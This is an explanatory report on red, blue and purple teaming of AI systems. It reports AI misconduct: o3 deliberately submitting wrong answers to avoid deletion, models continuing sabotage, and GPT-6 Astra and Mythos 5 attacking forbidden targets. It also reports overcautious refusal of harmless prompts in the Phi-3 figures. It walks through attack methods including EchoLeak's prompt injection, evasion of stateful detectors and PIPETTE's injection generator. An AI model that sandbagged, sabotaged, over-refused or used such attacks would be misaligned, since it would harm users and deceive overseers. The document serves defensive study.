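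This correction is unreliable when successes are rare. If the 2% comes from 4 mistakes in 200 harmless conversations, the true share of false alarms could plausibly be from 0.5% to 5%, which would put the corrected rate between 1.2% and 6.1%. It is better to have someone read all 60 flagged conversations, which takes about two hours and removes the false alarms. That person should also read a random sample of the unflagged conversations to estimate how many successes the software missed.

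### From a rate to a decision

To decide whether to release the assistant, the retailer can start from how many tries an attacker will get and how large a chance of success it can accept. Suppose it locks an account after 20 suspicious messages and accepts a 10% chance that a persistent visitor gets instructions for a poison within those 20. The highest acceptable success rate per try is then 1 − 0.9^(1/20), or about 0.5%. By the 3/n rule, 600 independent tries without a success would be enough.

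A plan that allows one success needs about 950 tries for the same bound. Testers have to choose a plan before they start, because if they add tries whenever a test goes badly and stop as soon as it looks good, they will pass too many bad versions. UK AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that helps evaluators decide when to stop a test.

The table applies this to the five unacceptable outcomes from the penetration test.

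| Outcome | Judge | A new version fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden refund | Payment records | One refund goes through |
| One customer's details in another's chat | Software that compares answers with customer records | One detail appears |
| Link to a false login page | A few lines of code | One outside link reaches the customer |
| Split claim gets past the fraud classifier | Staff who know which test claims are fraudulent | It catches fewer of the 200 test claims than the current version |
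| Instructions for a poison | People who read every flagged answer | One success occurs in 600 tries |

Staff need the statistics only for the assistant's own answers. Ordinary code should prevent the forbidden refunds and outside links every time, so a single failure means the code has a fault. The fraud classifier always gives the same score to the same claim, so staff can compare two versions on a fixed set of claims without random variation.

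An assistant that refused every request and a classifier that held every refund would pass all five tests. The retailer should therefore set a minimum for benign utility, which is how well the system does its ordinary work when not under attack. For example, it might require the assistant to complete at least 190 of 200 everyday requests and the classifier to hold no more honest refunds than before.

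A regression test checks whether an update has made a model worse. OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and also runs new rounds of automated attacks. Both are necessary because updates can weaken a model. OpenAI found lower resistance to jailbreaks in its GPT-6.2 models and adjusted how they respond to high-risk requests, according to the summary of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

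Large changes are easy to detect. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test that asked models for help evading biosecurity screening. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused, unlike comparable versions of earlier models. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, so someone who tested only the finished product would have missed the change.

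Small changes are much harder to detect. If an attack succeeds in 4 of 200 tries on the old version and 9 of 200 on the new one, the measured rate has more than doubled, but two equally secure versions could easily differ by that much. The retailer needs about 1,100 tries on each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%. It can't run that many for every attack after every change, so it should reserve such tests for the most serious outcomes.

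A company that runs many regression tests will also get false alarms. With 20 independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The retailer can repeat a failed test once, with new tries, before it blocks a release, but a test that staff repeat until it passes can't catch a regression.

### Models that recognise a test

All these numbers depend on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it does with customers. Malware analysts learned long ago not to assume this about the programs they test. They run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated computer where a program can do no damage. Some malware first checks for signs of a sandbox, such as the device names of a virtual machine or a mouse that never moves. If it finds them, it does nothing harmful, so an analyst who only watched it run would conclude that it was safe.

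Language models can also distinguish tests from real use. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on a Llama model's internal activity, and the classifiers could separate test prompts from real-use prompts. The model's internal activity therefore contained this information, but the result doesn't show that the model acted on it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 did change its behaviour. It took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted, and it worked out the correct answers but submitted wrong ones.

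Newer models show more signs of recognising tests. According to Forkast, the evaluation company Apollo Research found such signs in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found more of them in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. These counts probably understate how often models recognise tests, because a model can do so without mentioning it in writing.

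If a model can recognise tests, the measured success rate could be far too low. Suppose an attack succeeds in 2% of tries when the model treats the situation as real and never when it recognises a test. If the model recognises the test in 41.1% of tries, the testers will measure a rate of 1.2%. If it recognises the test in 95% of tries, they will measure 0.1%, and more tries will make that figure more precise without bringing it closer to 2%.

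The UK's AI Security Institute faces this difficulty when it tests whether models sabotage safety research. It found no unprompted sabotage in any model it tested. When it tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way, Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. But the institute lists models' growing awareness of evaluation as a limitation, and a result of zero could come from a well-behaved model or from one that detected the test.

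A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. Mythos 5 justified its attacks on real people in July by reasoning that they were part of a simulation. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models, in tests where another language model simulated everything it did. The attack rate alone doesn't show whether the model would have been just as willing to attack real targets or was less careful because the scene looked artificial.

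Malware analysts counter sandbox detection in two main ways. They make the sandbox look like a computer in daily use, and they search the program's code for the check and force the program past it. Only the first method transfers easily to language models. Nobody wrote a check into the model, so there is no code to bypass, and almost any detail in a prompt could reveal the test, such as an oddly tidy order history or a customer called Test User.

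The retailer can build its tests from real customer conversations, with names and addresses replaced, and insert the attacks into those. OpenAI did something similar when it compared two models on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of its coding agent. The retailer can also run the same attacks in an obviously artificial setting and compare the success rates. A large difference suggests that the assistant reacts to signs of a test, in which case the retailer should distrust the artificial result. Similar rates are weaker evidence that it doesn't react, because it may have recognised both settings as tests.

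## What should a blue team watch for, and how does it respond to an incident?

Tests before release find only some attacks, so the blue team has to notice the rest while customers are using the system. It can investigate only what the system has recorded. A web server usually logs the time, the account, the page requested and whether the request succeeded. The retailer could tell from these logs that its assistant paid a refund at 14:05, but not why.

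*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, lists the fields an AI system should log. The table adapts them to the retailer.

| Record | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|
| Customer's message | Whether the customer tried to manipulate the assistant |
| Retrieved documents and their versions | Whether a third party's text reached the model, and in which other conversations |
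| Full answer | Whether the customer received a false link or somebody else's details |
| Tool calls, including failed ones | What the assistant did and what it tried to do |
| Versions of the model, system prompt and settings | Whether the behaviour began with an update |
| Account and session number | Which events belong together |
| Number of tokens | Whether somebody is copying the model or running up the bill |
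| Refund claims and fraud scores | Whether a claimant was testing where the limits are |
| Records used in each round of training | Which versions of a model learned from a poisoned record |

The full answer matters because, as Microsoft points out, the same prompt may produce a different one the next day.

Such a log puts customers' privacy at risk, as OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) warns. Customers tell the assistant their addresses, and some explain a late return by describing an illness. A complete log is therefore a second customer database, which an intruder could easily search. The retailer could keep full conversations for 30 days, let staff open them only to investigate an alarm, and after that keep only the tool calls and version numbers. But a poisoned ticket may go undiscovered for six months, so the retailer has to keep the list of training records for as long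 as it keeps any model trained on them. Document versions cost little to store, and product pages contain no personal data.

### Familiar signals and signals that need a baseline

A blue team can spot some warning signs without knowing about the models. David C expects that attackers will usually need to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can reveal one early. If the refund tool rejects ten claims on other people's orders within an hour, someone should investigate, even though no money has been lost. Other familiar signs are a batch of new accounts, logins from unusual places and a large file leaving the server. One of OWASP's example rules blocks outgoing transfers of large files in common model formats.

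Other signals are useful only when compared with a baseline of the model's normal behaviour. For example, six product searches before a refund may or may not be unusual. The retailer has to measure how long answers normally are, how many conversations end in a refund, which tools the assistant uses and in what order, and how fraud scores vary over the day and the year. It should also check the baseline period for attacks, or an attack already under way will count as normal.

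OWASP suggests an alert when a model's confidence drops by 20% while unusual inputs triple, and another when one internet address fails more than 50 content checks in ten minutes. It offers these as illustrations and gives no figures for how many attacks they catch. The second alert would catch a careless script, but a supplier who plants one polite sentence on a product page might never fail a content check.

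### Drift or attack?

A model's results can also change without an attacker. Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in what those data mean, and it often makes the model less accurate. After Christmas, for example, many people return gifts that somebody else bought, and a fraud classifier trained on autumn claims may misjudge these returns. The Coalition for Secure AI lists the same drift measurements as possible signs of both poisoning and ordinary degradation, so a blue team cannot tell from the measurements alone which has occurred.

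Suppose the fraud classifier held 2% of claims in November but only 1.2% in January. The retailer can first run a fixed set of old claims through the current version. If the scores differ from November's, the model or the software around it has changed. Staff should then compare the file hashes with the configuration baseline and look at what went into the last retraining. If the scores are the same, the claims have changed.

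Staff then look at who is making the new claims and for which products. Gift returns should come from thousands of customers and cover many products. An attack is more likely if 300 of the claims concern one kettle and come from accounts opened in the same fortnight. OWASP similarly treats systematic errors that favour an attacker's goal as a sign of compromise. Staff should also check a random sample of low-scoring claims by hand, because a patient fraudster can spread claims over many products and wait for the January rush. Drift and an attack can happen together, so a harmless explanation for most of the change doesn't rule out an attack.

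### Ten attacks in a million requests

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of a million requests are attacks, and a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. It will raise about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

In general, if a share b of requests are attacks, and the detector flags a share t of the attacks and a share f of the harmless requests, the share of alarms that are real is tb / (tb + f(1 − b)). Catching every attack would add only one true alarm per ten million requests. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise the share of alarms that are real to 9%.

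Whether this matters depends on the volume. If the retailer receives 10,000 messages a day, it takes 100 days to reach a million. One person could read the ten or so daily alarms in 20 minutes and would find a real attack about every ten days. A company with a million requests an hour would need about 34 people on duty at all times to read its alarms. The retailer's bigger problem is probably boredom, since someone who has dismissed 99 false alarms may well dismiss a real one too.

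The retailer can make a larger share of its alarms real by checking only the requests where an attack could do harm. If 20,000 of the million requests lead to a refund call, and all ten attacks are among them, the same detector raises about 20 false alarms, and a third of its alarms are real. The retailer can increase that share further by keeping only alarms from new accounts. If 90% of the attacks but only 5% of the harmless requests come from new accounts, about nine true alarms and one false one would remain.

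That calculation assumes the two signals' errors are independent. Two filters that both check the wording tend to misclassify the same messages, so combining wording with something unrelated, such as the account's history, works better. But the account's age is useless against an indirect injection, because the account belongs to an innocent customer.

Some alarms are almost never false. For example, the retailer could add an invented customer to its database, with an address that appears nowhere else. No legitimate request needs that record, so if the address appears in an answer, data has leaked. The retailer can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. After a weak alarm, holding a refund for a few hours does little harm, but closing the account would usually be a serious mistake.

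The 99% in this example is also optimistic, because it would have to hold against attackers who adapt to the detector, and prompt-injection filters have done badly against such attackers.

### Detecting repeated probing

Attackers seldom stop after one try, so it helps to count alarms by account. If 100,000 customers each send ten harmless messages, chance alone will produce two or more alarms for only four or five of them. The actual number will be higher, because a customer who writes unusually may set off the detector every time.

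A stateful detector stores earlier queries, even those that looked harmless, because someone searching for an adversarial example submits many slightly different versions of one input. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built one to detect attacks on image classifiers. It turned each image into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists, and compared that list with those from the account's earlier queries. If a new image was too close to many previous ones, the system treated the account as an attacker's.

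An attacker could avoid this by using several accounts. A later defence, Blacklight, therefore compared queries from all accounts and rejected those that were too similar. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) defeated Blacklight and other such defences in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*. Their attacker used the rejections to work out how different two queries had to be, then made each change just large enough to avoid rejection. Success rates rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on several sets of images.

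The attack relied on the attacker learning immediately whether the defence had detected a query. The retailer can withhold that information by sending suspicious refund claims to the same manual review as other held claims, so a fraudster sees only a delay.

For language models, OWASP recommends a looser version of the same idea. Software tracks how a user's prompts change over time, looks for prompts with similar meanings from different accounts, and keeps fingerprints of known malicious prompts to find variations. OWASP doesn't report how well this works, and an AI agent can easily write a thousand messages with little wording in common. Payment cards, delivery addresses and devices are harder to vary than words, so they are probably a better way to link accounts.

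### Model extraction on an industrial scale

Developers of the largest language models have had to link accounts on a much larger scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models' abilities. Developers call this kind of copying distillation and routinely do it with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbade it here. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

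That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily reach. Although the total was enormous, a per-account limit would have missed much of the campaign unless it was low enough to annoy ordinary users. According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers noticed an earlier sign in 2024 that was more familiar to security staff: people allegedly linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data out through OpenAI's API. Google has reported similar attempts against its Gemini models.

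In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. It names the same three companies and adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It recommends watching for accounts that reach their maximum use as soon as they open, traffic as heavy as a large company's, and more use than the type of subscription would suggest. For example, if a personal subscription is busy day and night, a team or a program is probably using it.

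The copiers made such signals harder to see. They sent requests directly, through cloud providers, and through resellers that hide who the customer is. If a developer blocked one route, the copiers' software switched to another. Each provider saw only part of the traffic, so the agencies want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see.

The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers, to make the copied data less useful. Unlike a rejection, this doesn't reveal the detection. But the agencies report that copiers test the quality of the answers to find such countermeasures. Because of the base-rate problem, some altered answers would also go to honest customers, who would unknowingly pay for worse advice. A developer would need very strong evidence that an account is copying before doing this.

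The advisory is more useful for its signals than as proof of its broader claims. The NSA, CISA and FBI conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. Scale shows that the companies copied a great deal, but not how much the copying improved their models. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, although both came out after that period.

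Detection hasn't ended the practice. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both made their accusations early in the year, and in September the agencies still described the campaigns as ongoing.

### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's e-mails and documents, shows which records would matter in a prompt injection. Researchers at Aim Security discovered it, named it EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. It became public in June, when a critical Copilot flaw entered the US vulnerability database, according to SectigoStore's *4 Key SMB Takeaways from OWASP’s GenAI Security Incident Response Guide*. OWASP reports that no customers were compromised, so this was a demonstration, though attackers could have repeated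 it.

The attack began with an e-mail to someone at the target company and didn't require them to click on anything. The e-mail's instructions were worded as if they were meant for the recipient, so Microsoft's filter for injected prompts let them through. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the e-mail along with other documents, follow the instructions, and put confidential information into a web address in its answer. The researchers wrote the link in a form that Copilot's link removal missed, and used quirks of Microsoft's SharePoint and Teams to get around the limits on outside connections.

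A log of questions and accounts would have shown an employee asking an ordinary question. The list of retrieved documents would have included an outsider's e-mail largely unrelated to the question, and the full answer would have contained an odd link. A network monitor might well have missed the leak, because the connection went through Microsoft's own services.

The Coalition for Secure AI's sample playbook for prompt injection would probably have missed EchoLeak too. In its first step, software scans the input for known attack patterns, and if it finds none, the procedure ends. EchoLeak's e-mail was written to avoid matching such patterns. Suspicious results, such as a link to an unknown site or a run of odd refunds, should therefore also trigger the retailer's procedure.

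### An incident at the retailer

Suppose that on Monday morning, staff notice 60 refunds for the same kettle over the weekend, when the usual number is about three. The refunds went to 45 accounts. The refund tool accepted every request because each was below the limit for automatic refunds and the retailer refunds faulty goods before customers return them.

**Containment.** Staff should first switch off the refund tool. An analyst used to stolen passwords would lock the 45 accounts instead, but if the cause is a sentence on a product page, most of them may belong to innocent customers, and the next person who asks about the kettle will set off another refund. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends disabling tools when the affected system is an agent, and quarantining the source when a system retrieves documents. The assistant can keep answering questions while staff pay urgent refunds by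 hand. Staff should also stop any planned retraining, in case the training data already includes the fraudulent refunds.

The guide advises copying the evidence before containment. Here, staff can switch off the tool first and make the copies a few minutes later, because switching it off destroys no evidence and every hour it stays on costs money. They still need to save the document store, the models and the logs before they remove the page.

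Someone must have the authority to do this. In the guide's example, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and the legal department advises. Involving all three could take hours on a Sunday night. Since switching off one tool is easy to reverse, the retailer could let whoever is on duty do it alone.

**Finding the cause.** The logs show that the assistant had read the latest version of one seller's page in all 60 cases. Staff replay the same conversations 50 times on an isolated copy. The assistant requests a refund in 31 runs with the page and in none without it. A single replay with the page might not have produced a refund request, but this difference is far too large to be chance.

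The page should have been harmless anyway, because ordinary code is meant to remove the assistant's access to refunds before the assistant reads a seller's text. The version history shows that an update on Thursday broke this safeguard. The investigators can repair that fault in the code, though not the weakness they also found in the model.

Another language model could help them search thousands of conversations, but it would also read the attacker's hidden instruction. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that forensic tools can become targets and suggests isolating them. The model the retailer uses for this search should have no access to the refund tool or the internet.

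They then have to find out how far the damage spread. OWASP includes datasets, other models and the decisions based on their output in this search, as well as the machines that conventional responders would check. The fraud classifier had its monthly retraining on Saturday night, and the new training data included 40 of the kettle refunds, labelled as honest because no one had challenged them. The injection had therefore poisoned the classifier too, although the classifier cannot read text.

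In the removal stage, staff delete the page, restore the check and add a test that will fail if the check breaks again. They can also delete the 40 records from the database, but that doesn't undo the changes that training on them made to the classifier's parameters. Those changes aren't in a separate part of the model that staff could delete like a malicious file, so they have to reinstate last month's classifier or train a new one without those records.

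This is fairly easy because they know which records are bad. If they knew only that the attack had started some time in autumn, they might have to discard months of honest refunds as well, and the classifier would be worse at recognising recent kinds of fraud. Poisoned tickets in the assistant's fine-tuning data would take more work to fix, because the retailer would have to repeat the fine-tuning from a clean copy of the base model. If the base model itself were poisoned, the retailer could only restrict the assistant, choose another model or wait for the developer to fix it. A company that rents its model depends on the provider for all changes to the parameters, and Copilot's customers likewise depended on Microsoft to fix EchoLeak.

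**Recovery.** The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring a service in stages, with criteria for each stage and closer monitoring than usual. The retailer could first have staff approve every refund the assistant requests, then allow automatic refunds up to €20, and return to the old limit after two weeks without incident. Before each stage, testers repeat the attack in several wordings and confirm that the code blocks the refund every time. They also run the new classifier on hand-checked claims, including some for kettles.

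The retailer must also decide whom to inform. No personal data leaked, so European data protection law probably doesn't require a report. If the assistant had disclosed customers' addresses, the retailer would normally have had 72 hours to notify the regulator. The retailer should search the logs for such a leak before deciding, because the sentence that produced the refunds may have produced other answers too.

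**Learning.** The guide suggests holding a review within one to two weeks to find weaknesses in the system, not to assign blame. The retailer can also warn others. The US agency CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) describes how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents with the government and each other. The guidance is still developing, and NIST plans to update its incident-response practices for attacks on AI.

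In the review, staff should ask why nobody noticed the attack until Monday. If the first false refund came at six on Friday evening and staff saw the problem at nine on Monday morning, the attack ran for 63 hours. An alarm after the tenth refund for one product in a day would have stopped it much earlier. Before adding that rule, staff should run it on last year's records and count how often a sale or a faulty batch would have set it off.

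## What does purple teaming become when the fix is retraining?

After the kettle incident, the retailer's testers and blue team could rerun the attack together. In an ordinary purple-team exercise, the red team announces a known technique and carries it out while the blue team watches its logs and alarms. A control may block the attack, an alarm may go off, or the blue team may notice nothing. If the result is unsatisfactory, the two teams find out why, change a setting or a rule, and repeat the technique.

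This loop works well on everything around a model. Suppose the red team hides an instruction on a copied product page, the assistant requests a refund, and no alarm goes off. The teams find that the code removes the assistant's refund access too late and that the alarm counts refunds per account instead of per product. A developer and an analyst fix these faults, and the red team repeats the attack. To retest the alarm, the teams have to switch off the repaired access check on their test copy, because it would otherwise block the refunds before they reach the alarm.

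OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two such collaborations. CAISI found two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI's testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack on the model. This worked about half the time, and would have let an attacker control the computer in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It doesn't describe the repair, but it probably changed the software, because a day is very little time to retrain and test a large model.

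From May 2025, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product and how it enforced its policies. For some weaknesses, however, OpenAI trained its monitoring classifiers further. Retraining adds a second loop that ordinary software lacks, in which the team collects successful attacks, trains the model to respond correctly to them, and then tests both its resistance to attack and its usefulness.

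### Early versions of the second loop

*Color Teams for Machine Learning Development* (Kalin, Noever and Ciolino, 2021) adapts the colour-coded teams of software security to machine learning. A yellow team builds the model, a red team attacks it and a blue team proposes defences. An orange team teaches the builders about attacks, a purple team turns successful attacks into defence strategies, and a green team works those strategies into the next model. The proposal includes no experiment, and a small retailer could hardly staff six teams. Kalin and colleagues already recognised that a security patch for a model "may look a lot like a new model". They also sensibly recommend that if a team can't fix an attack without missing its performance targets, it should carry the attack forward as a known risk for a review board.

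Microsoft ran the second loop on its small Phi-3 language models and called it a "break-fix" cycle. According to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), the developers prepared safety examples, trained the model on them, and used automatic tests to choose the best versions. An independent red team then attacked those versions, and its findings determined what went into the next round of training. After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful answers on average to prompts the red team had used. Because the red team's findings had also guided the training, this figure is much better evidence that Microsoft fixed the known problems than that it prevented others. The red team could still get violent and sexual content from a later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, through role-play over several messages.

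The cycle also meant watching for excessive caution. On a public test, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of harmful prompts but also 26.4% of harmless ones, whereas Phi-3-medium refused 79.0% and 12.4%. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* notes that models which refuse more harmful prompts often refuse more harmless ones too. The trade-off isn't fixed, though, because a Llama 3 model refused 81.5% of the harmful prompts and only 2.4% of the harmless ones.

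The retailer can use the same loop on its fraud classifier. Staff can label the testers' split claims from the penetration test as fraudulent and use them as training examples. The retailer should hold back some of the claims for the retest, along with legitimate returns that customers sent in several parcels.

### More successful attacks, a weaker defender

Retraining a language model takes many more examples of attacks than a few testers can write, so researchers train other models to produce them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that choosing the attacking model that succeeds most often can be a mistake.

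They compared two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for writing prompt injections that work and so makes it more likely to write similar ones. Each attacker trained against small undefended agents on 560 task pairs, each with a user's task and a harmful task for the attacker to inject. Against an agent based on the Qwen3-4B model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. PISmith also collected more successful injections, 7,132 against 4,282.

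The researchers then trained agents on each collection in two ways. In imitation training, the agent copies the actions that an undefended agent took when there was no injection. In reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its own actions and earns a reward only if it completes the user's task without doing the attacker's. They tested the results on 40 new task pairs from AgentDojo with three attacks that hadn't appeared in training. One used prewritten texts that imitate the format of a chat. In the other two, called TAP and Genetic, a language model repeatedly rewrote the injection, with up to about 250 attempts per pair.

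The table gives the number of pairs on which the most successful of the three attacks worked. It also shows benign utility, the number of ordinary tasks each agent completed with no attack. The third collection comes from PIPETTE's own attacker.

| Source of attacks | Training | Qwen: attacked pairs lost (of 40) | Qwen: ordinary tasks done (of 97) | Llama: attacked pairs lost (of 40) | Llama: ordinary tasks done (of 97) |
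|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | Reinforcement | 11 | 53 | 10 | 29 |
| PISmith | Reinforcement | 19 | 59 | 11 | 25 |
| PIPETTE | Reinforcement | 8 | 58 | 4 | 34 |
| RL-Hammer | Imitation | 6 | 48 | 6 | 15 |
| PISmith | Imitation | 5 | 52 | 8 | 16 |
| PIPETTE | Imitation | 1 | 57 | 2 | 29 |

Before training, the Qwen agent completed 60 ordinary tasks and the Llama agent 39.

PISmith was the more successful attacker, but training Qwen on its attacks with reinforcement learning produced a weaker agent than training on RL-Hammer's. The agent trained on PISmith's attacks lost 19 of 40 pairs (47.5%), while the one trained on RL-Hammer's lost 11 (27.5%). PISmith's attacks also gave slightly worse protection in both Llama comparisons, but slightly better protection when Qwen was trained by imitation.

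Forty pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The rough 95% confidence intervals overlap (33–63% for PISmith and 16–43% for RL-Hammer), and the other three differences are only one or two pairs. The intervals also don't account for random variation between training runs. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that a more successful attacker supplies better training data, but it is weak evidence that it usually supplies worse data.

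The percentages also don't show how often attacks would succeed on typical tasks, because the 40 pairs are a stress test. The rewriting attacks are expensive to run, so He and colleagues chose pairs on which prewritten attacks had already fooled the undefended Qwen agent.

### Rewarding new strategies

The researchers think this happened because the attackers found a few strategies that worked and reworded them thousands of times. An injection might claim that the agent has already finished the user's task, or present the harmful task as an item on a to-do list. Once an attacker finds such a trick, reusing it is the easiest way to earn rewards. The measures that RL-Hammer and PISmith use to encourage variety apply to the wording, so an attacker can satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on 5,000 versions of one trick may therefore still be vulnerable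 to a different one.

PIPETTE therefore gives its attacker an extra reward for using strategies that its earlier attacks don't cover. The procedure has six steps:

1. The attacker writes six injections for a task pair, and the researchers' software tries each on an undefended agent.
2. For each injection that works, a small language model describes the strategies in general terms, leaving out details such as account numbers.
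3. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, x. An algorithm then looks for 32 basic strategies, d₁ to d₃₂, such that each x is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. Together they form a "dictionary" of known strategies.
4. When a later injection works, the algorithm picks the five basic strategies that contribute most to reconstructing its description. A larger language model grades how completely these five explain the injection, which gives a score E from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).
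5. The attacker gets an extra reward of 1 − E if the injection worked and nothing if it failed. A reworded old attack with E = 1 earns no extra reward, while one with E = 0.25 earns 0.75. Nonsense earns nothing, however original it is.
6. After every 25 training steps, the algorithm rebuilds the dictionary. It adds descriptions with scores below 0.5 and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't return to an earlier strategy and be paid for it again.

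PIPETTE's attacker succeeded on 70.54% of the training pairs on Qwen, slightly more than PISmith. Training on its attacks also gave the best protection in all four comparisons. With reinforcement learning, the agent trained on PIPETTE's attacks lost 8 pairs, compared with 19 for PISmith's attacks and 11 for RL-Hammer's. The difference from PISmith is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference from RL-Hammer could easily be due to chance.

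To check their explanation, the researchers measured how well the strategies in each collection accounted for the unseen chat-format attacks. On Qwen, the average score was about 0.60 for PIPETTE and 0.20 for RL-Hammer, and PISmith's score stopped improving early. These results fit the explanation, but nobody has compared the grading model's judgements with people's. PIPETTE's collection was also the largest, at 8,299 injections on Qwen, and the three attackers sampled their attempts differently. For these reasons, He and colleagues don't claim that poor coverage of strategies is the only cause.

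### The price in ordinary work

Imitation training gave the best protection in the table, but after training on RL-Hammer's attacks, the Llama agent completed 15 ordinary tasks instead of 39. The agent may have learned to stop whenever a document contains anything resembling a command. Refusing is reasonable in a jailbreak, where the request itself is harmful, but an agent facing an indirect injection still has to use the rest of the document to help an innocent user.

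Reinforcement learning usually preserved more of the agents' usefulness, but its single reward for a whole task is a crude signal. An agent that ignores the injection but gives up on the task and an agent that obeys the attacker both score zero, although they need different corrections.

PIPETTE's own training method, applied to its own collection of attacks, adds two kinds of guidance. First, the agent learns to check whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. Second, the method scores each token the agent writes. Because the researchers know exactly where the injection is, they can compute how likely the token would be if the agent had been told to ignore the injection, and how likely if it had been told to obey. Tokens that fit the first case better get a higher score. With both additions, the Qwen agent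 completed 63 ordinary tasks and the Llama agent 40, so neither showed a loss.

The full method also worked on larger models. The Genetic attack's success fell from 37 to 4 of the 40 pairs on GPT-OSS-20B, and from 28 to 2 on Qwen3.6-27B. The rough 95% intervals for the success rates after training are 4–23% and 1–17%. Both models completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before. Under the same attack, however, the Qwen3.6-27B agent completed 36 of 40 user tasks, down from 39. A team that measures usefulness only on clean documents would miss this loss.

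PIPETTE calls its method purple teaming but goes through the loop only once. It didn't train a new attacker against the finished agents, so it could have missed weaknesses that the training introduced. The attacks in the retest came from a model with only 4 billion parameters, and its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. Nasr and colleagues had more success against one published defence when they used what they knew about how it worked, so an attacker that used knowledge of PIPETTE could also do better.

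### What developers report

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google used the second loop for Gemini 2.5. The team invented varied conversations in which the model used tools and handled private data, and inserted attacks that had worked. To get correct answers, it warned the model not to reveal private information. It kept the answers in which the model did what the user asked and ignored the injection. It then trained the model to answer that way without the warning, and added reinforcement learning.

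The team first retested with 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% on the new one. The team then let the attack methods adapt to the new model, Gemini 2.5. TAP, one of the methods in the PIPETTE tests, still stole a passport number through a calendar tool in 94.6% of cases, compared with 100% before. In an e-mail test, its success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6%. A method that builds strings of odd tokens dropped from 98.6% to zero in the calendar test. Across three methods and two tools, the average success rate fell by 47 percentage points. The calendar tool wasn't in the training data, but the attack methods were the same in training and testing, so the results may overstate resistance to methods the team didn't use.

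Combining the trained model with the warning reduced TAP's success in the calendar test from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had held it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in this test seems to have come from the warning. That warning would get in the way of a user who wants the assistant to send a passport number to a hotel. Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss of general ability from the training itself, citing Gemini's score on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. That score is better evidence about conversation than about e-mail and calendar tasks. The researchers call adversarial training necessary but not sufficient and recommend combining it with limits outside the model.

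OpenAI used both loops on the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an attacking model that could try an injection on a simulated agent, read the agent's reasoning and revise the attack before submitting it. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted e-mail made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also used records of the attacks to find ways to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. OpenAI doesn't give attack success rates before and after these changes, so readers can't tell how much either loop helped.

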